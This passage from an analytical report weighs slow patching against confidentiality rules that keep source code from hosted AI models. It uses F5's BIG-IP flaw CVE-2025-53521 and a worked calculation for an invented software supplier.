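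The rules do less harm where an attacker gains little from a better model. Amazon's firewall attacker needed only weak passwords, and the intruders at F5 reportedly got in through software that the company had left exposed. Letting a hosted model read more source code wouldn't have stopped either attack.

### Slow patching as a rival explanation

A supplier's fix doesn't protect a defender until the defender installs it. Verizon's 2025 breach report found that organisations fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws it tracked in devices at the edge of the network, such as firewalls, and took a median of 32 days to do so. Across all kinds of systems, the security ratings company Bitsight measured a median of 174 days in 2024 for flaws that attackers were known to exploit. Firms probably fix edge devices sooner because they face the internet. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, found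 that attackers were much faster, taking an average of five days to exploit flaws in 2023, down from 32 in the two years before.

F5's customers downloaded the new releases 24,000 times in the first week, though that doesn't show how many devices were still unpatched. One of the flaws F5 fixed on 15 October 2025 was in the part of BIG-IP that controls who may log in to an organisation's applications. F5 believed at the time that attackers could use it only to disrupt the device. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) reports that in March 2026 F5 found that the flaw let attackers run their own code, and that someone was already doing so. CISA then gave federal agencies three days to deal with it.

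By then the fix was more than five months old, and it worked. Customers who installed it promptly may have avoided the attacks, but they can't be certain, because F5 didn't say when the attacks began and some devices may have been broken into before October. Help Net Security doesn't connect the attacks to the stolen files.

F5's severity rating contributed to what looks like a clear case of slow patching. NCSC New Zealand's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026) gives the original score as 7.5 out of 10, which F5 later raised to 9.8. Many firms fix the most severe flaws first, so the lower score gave them a reason to wait. A better analysis of the flaw in October, whether by a person or a model, might have led more customers to patch in time. Some of the harm from slow patching may therefore come from poor analysis of the code.

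This rough calculation of how scanning and patching interact treats the invented firm as a supplier whose customers have to install its fixes. Under its confidentiality rule, the firm fixes 45 flaws and leaves 55. If the hosted model could read everything, the firm would fix 60 and leave 40. Attackers find a fifth of the remaining flaws over a year at a steady rate, so they can use each one they find for half the year on average. They also study the published fixes and turn a fifth of them into working attacks within five days. The table adds up the days in a year on which attackers can use each flaw against one customer.

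| Customer | Under the confidentiality rule | With the hosted model on all code |
|---|---|---|
| Patches after 32 days | 2,250 | 1,780 |
| Doesn't patch that year | 5,250 | 5,780 |
| Average, if 54% patch after 32 days and the rest don't | 3,630 | 3,620 |

When the supplier uses the better model, a customer that patches after a month is about a fifth better off, but a customer that doesn't patch is worse off, because attackers learn from every published fix about a flaw that the customer still has. With the patching rate from Verizon's report, the two effects almost exactly cancel for the average customer. If attackers could use only a tenth of the published fixes, the average customer would be about 10% better off with the better model.

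Models may make this worse, because they help attackers compare a fixed program with the old version to find what changed. Models also help maintainers write fixes, but Dahlman expects reports of flaws to grow faster than the capacity to deal with them. Nine days after the PHP fixes came out, Whittaker wrote that millions of websites and servers were still unpatched, and expected patching to continue for some time because PHP is built into so many systems.

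When customers have to install updates themselves, a software supplier may protect them more by making updates automatic than by negotiating permission to show its remaining confidential files to a hosted model. A bank that writes and runs its own payment service, by contrast, can install a fix before anyone outside learns of the flaw. It therefore gets the full benefit of a better scan and loses the most when a rule prevents one.
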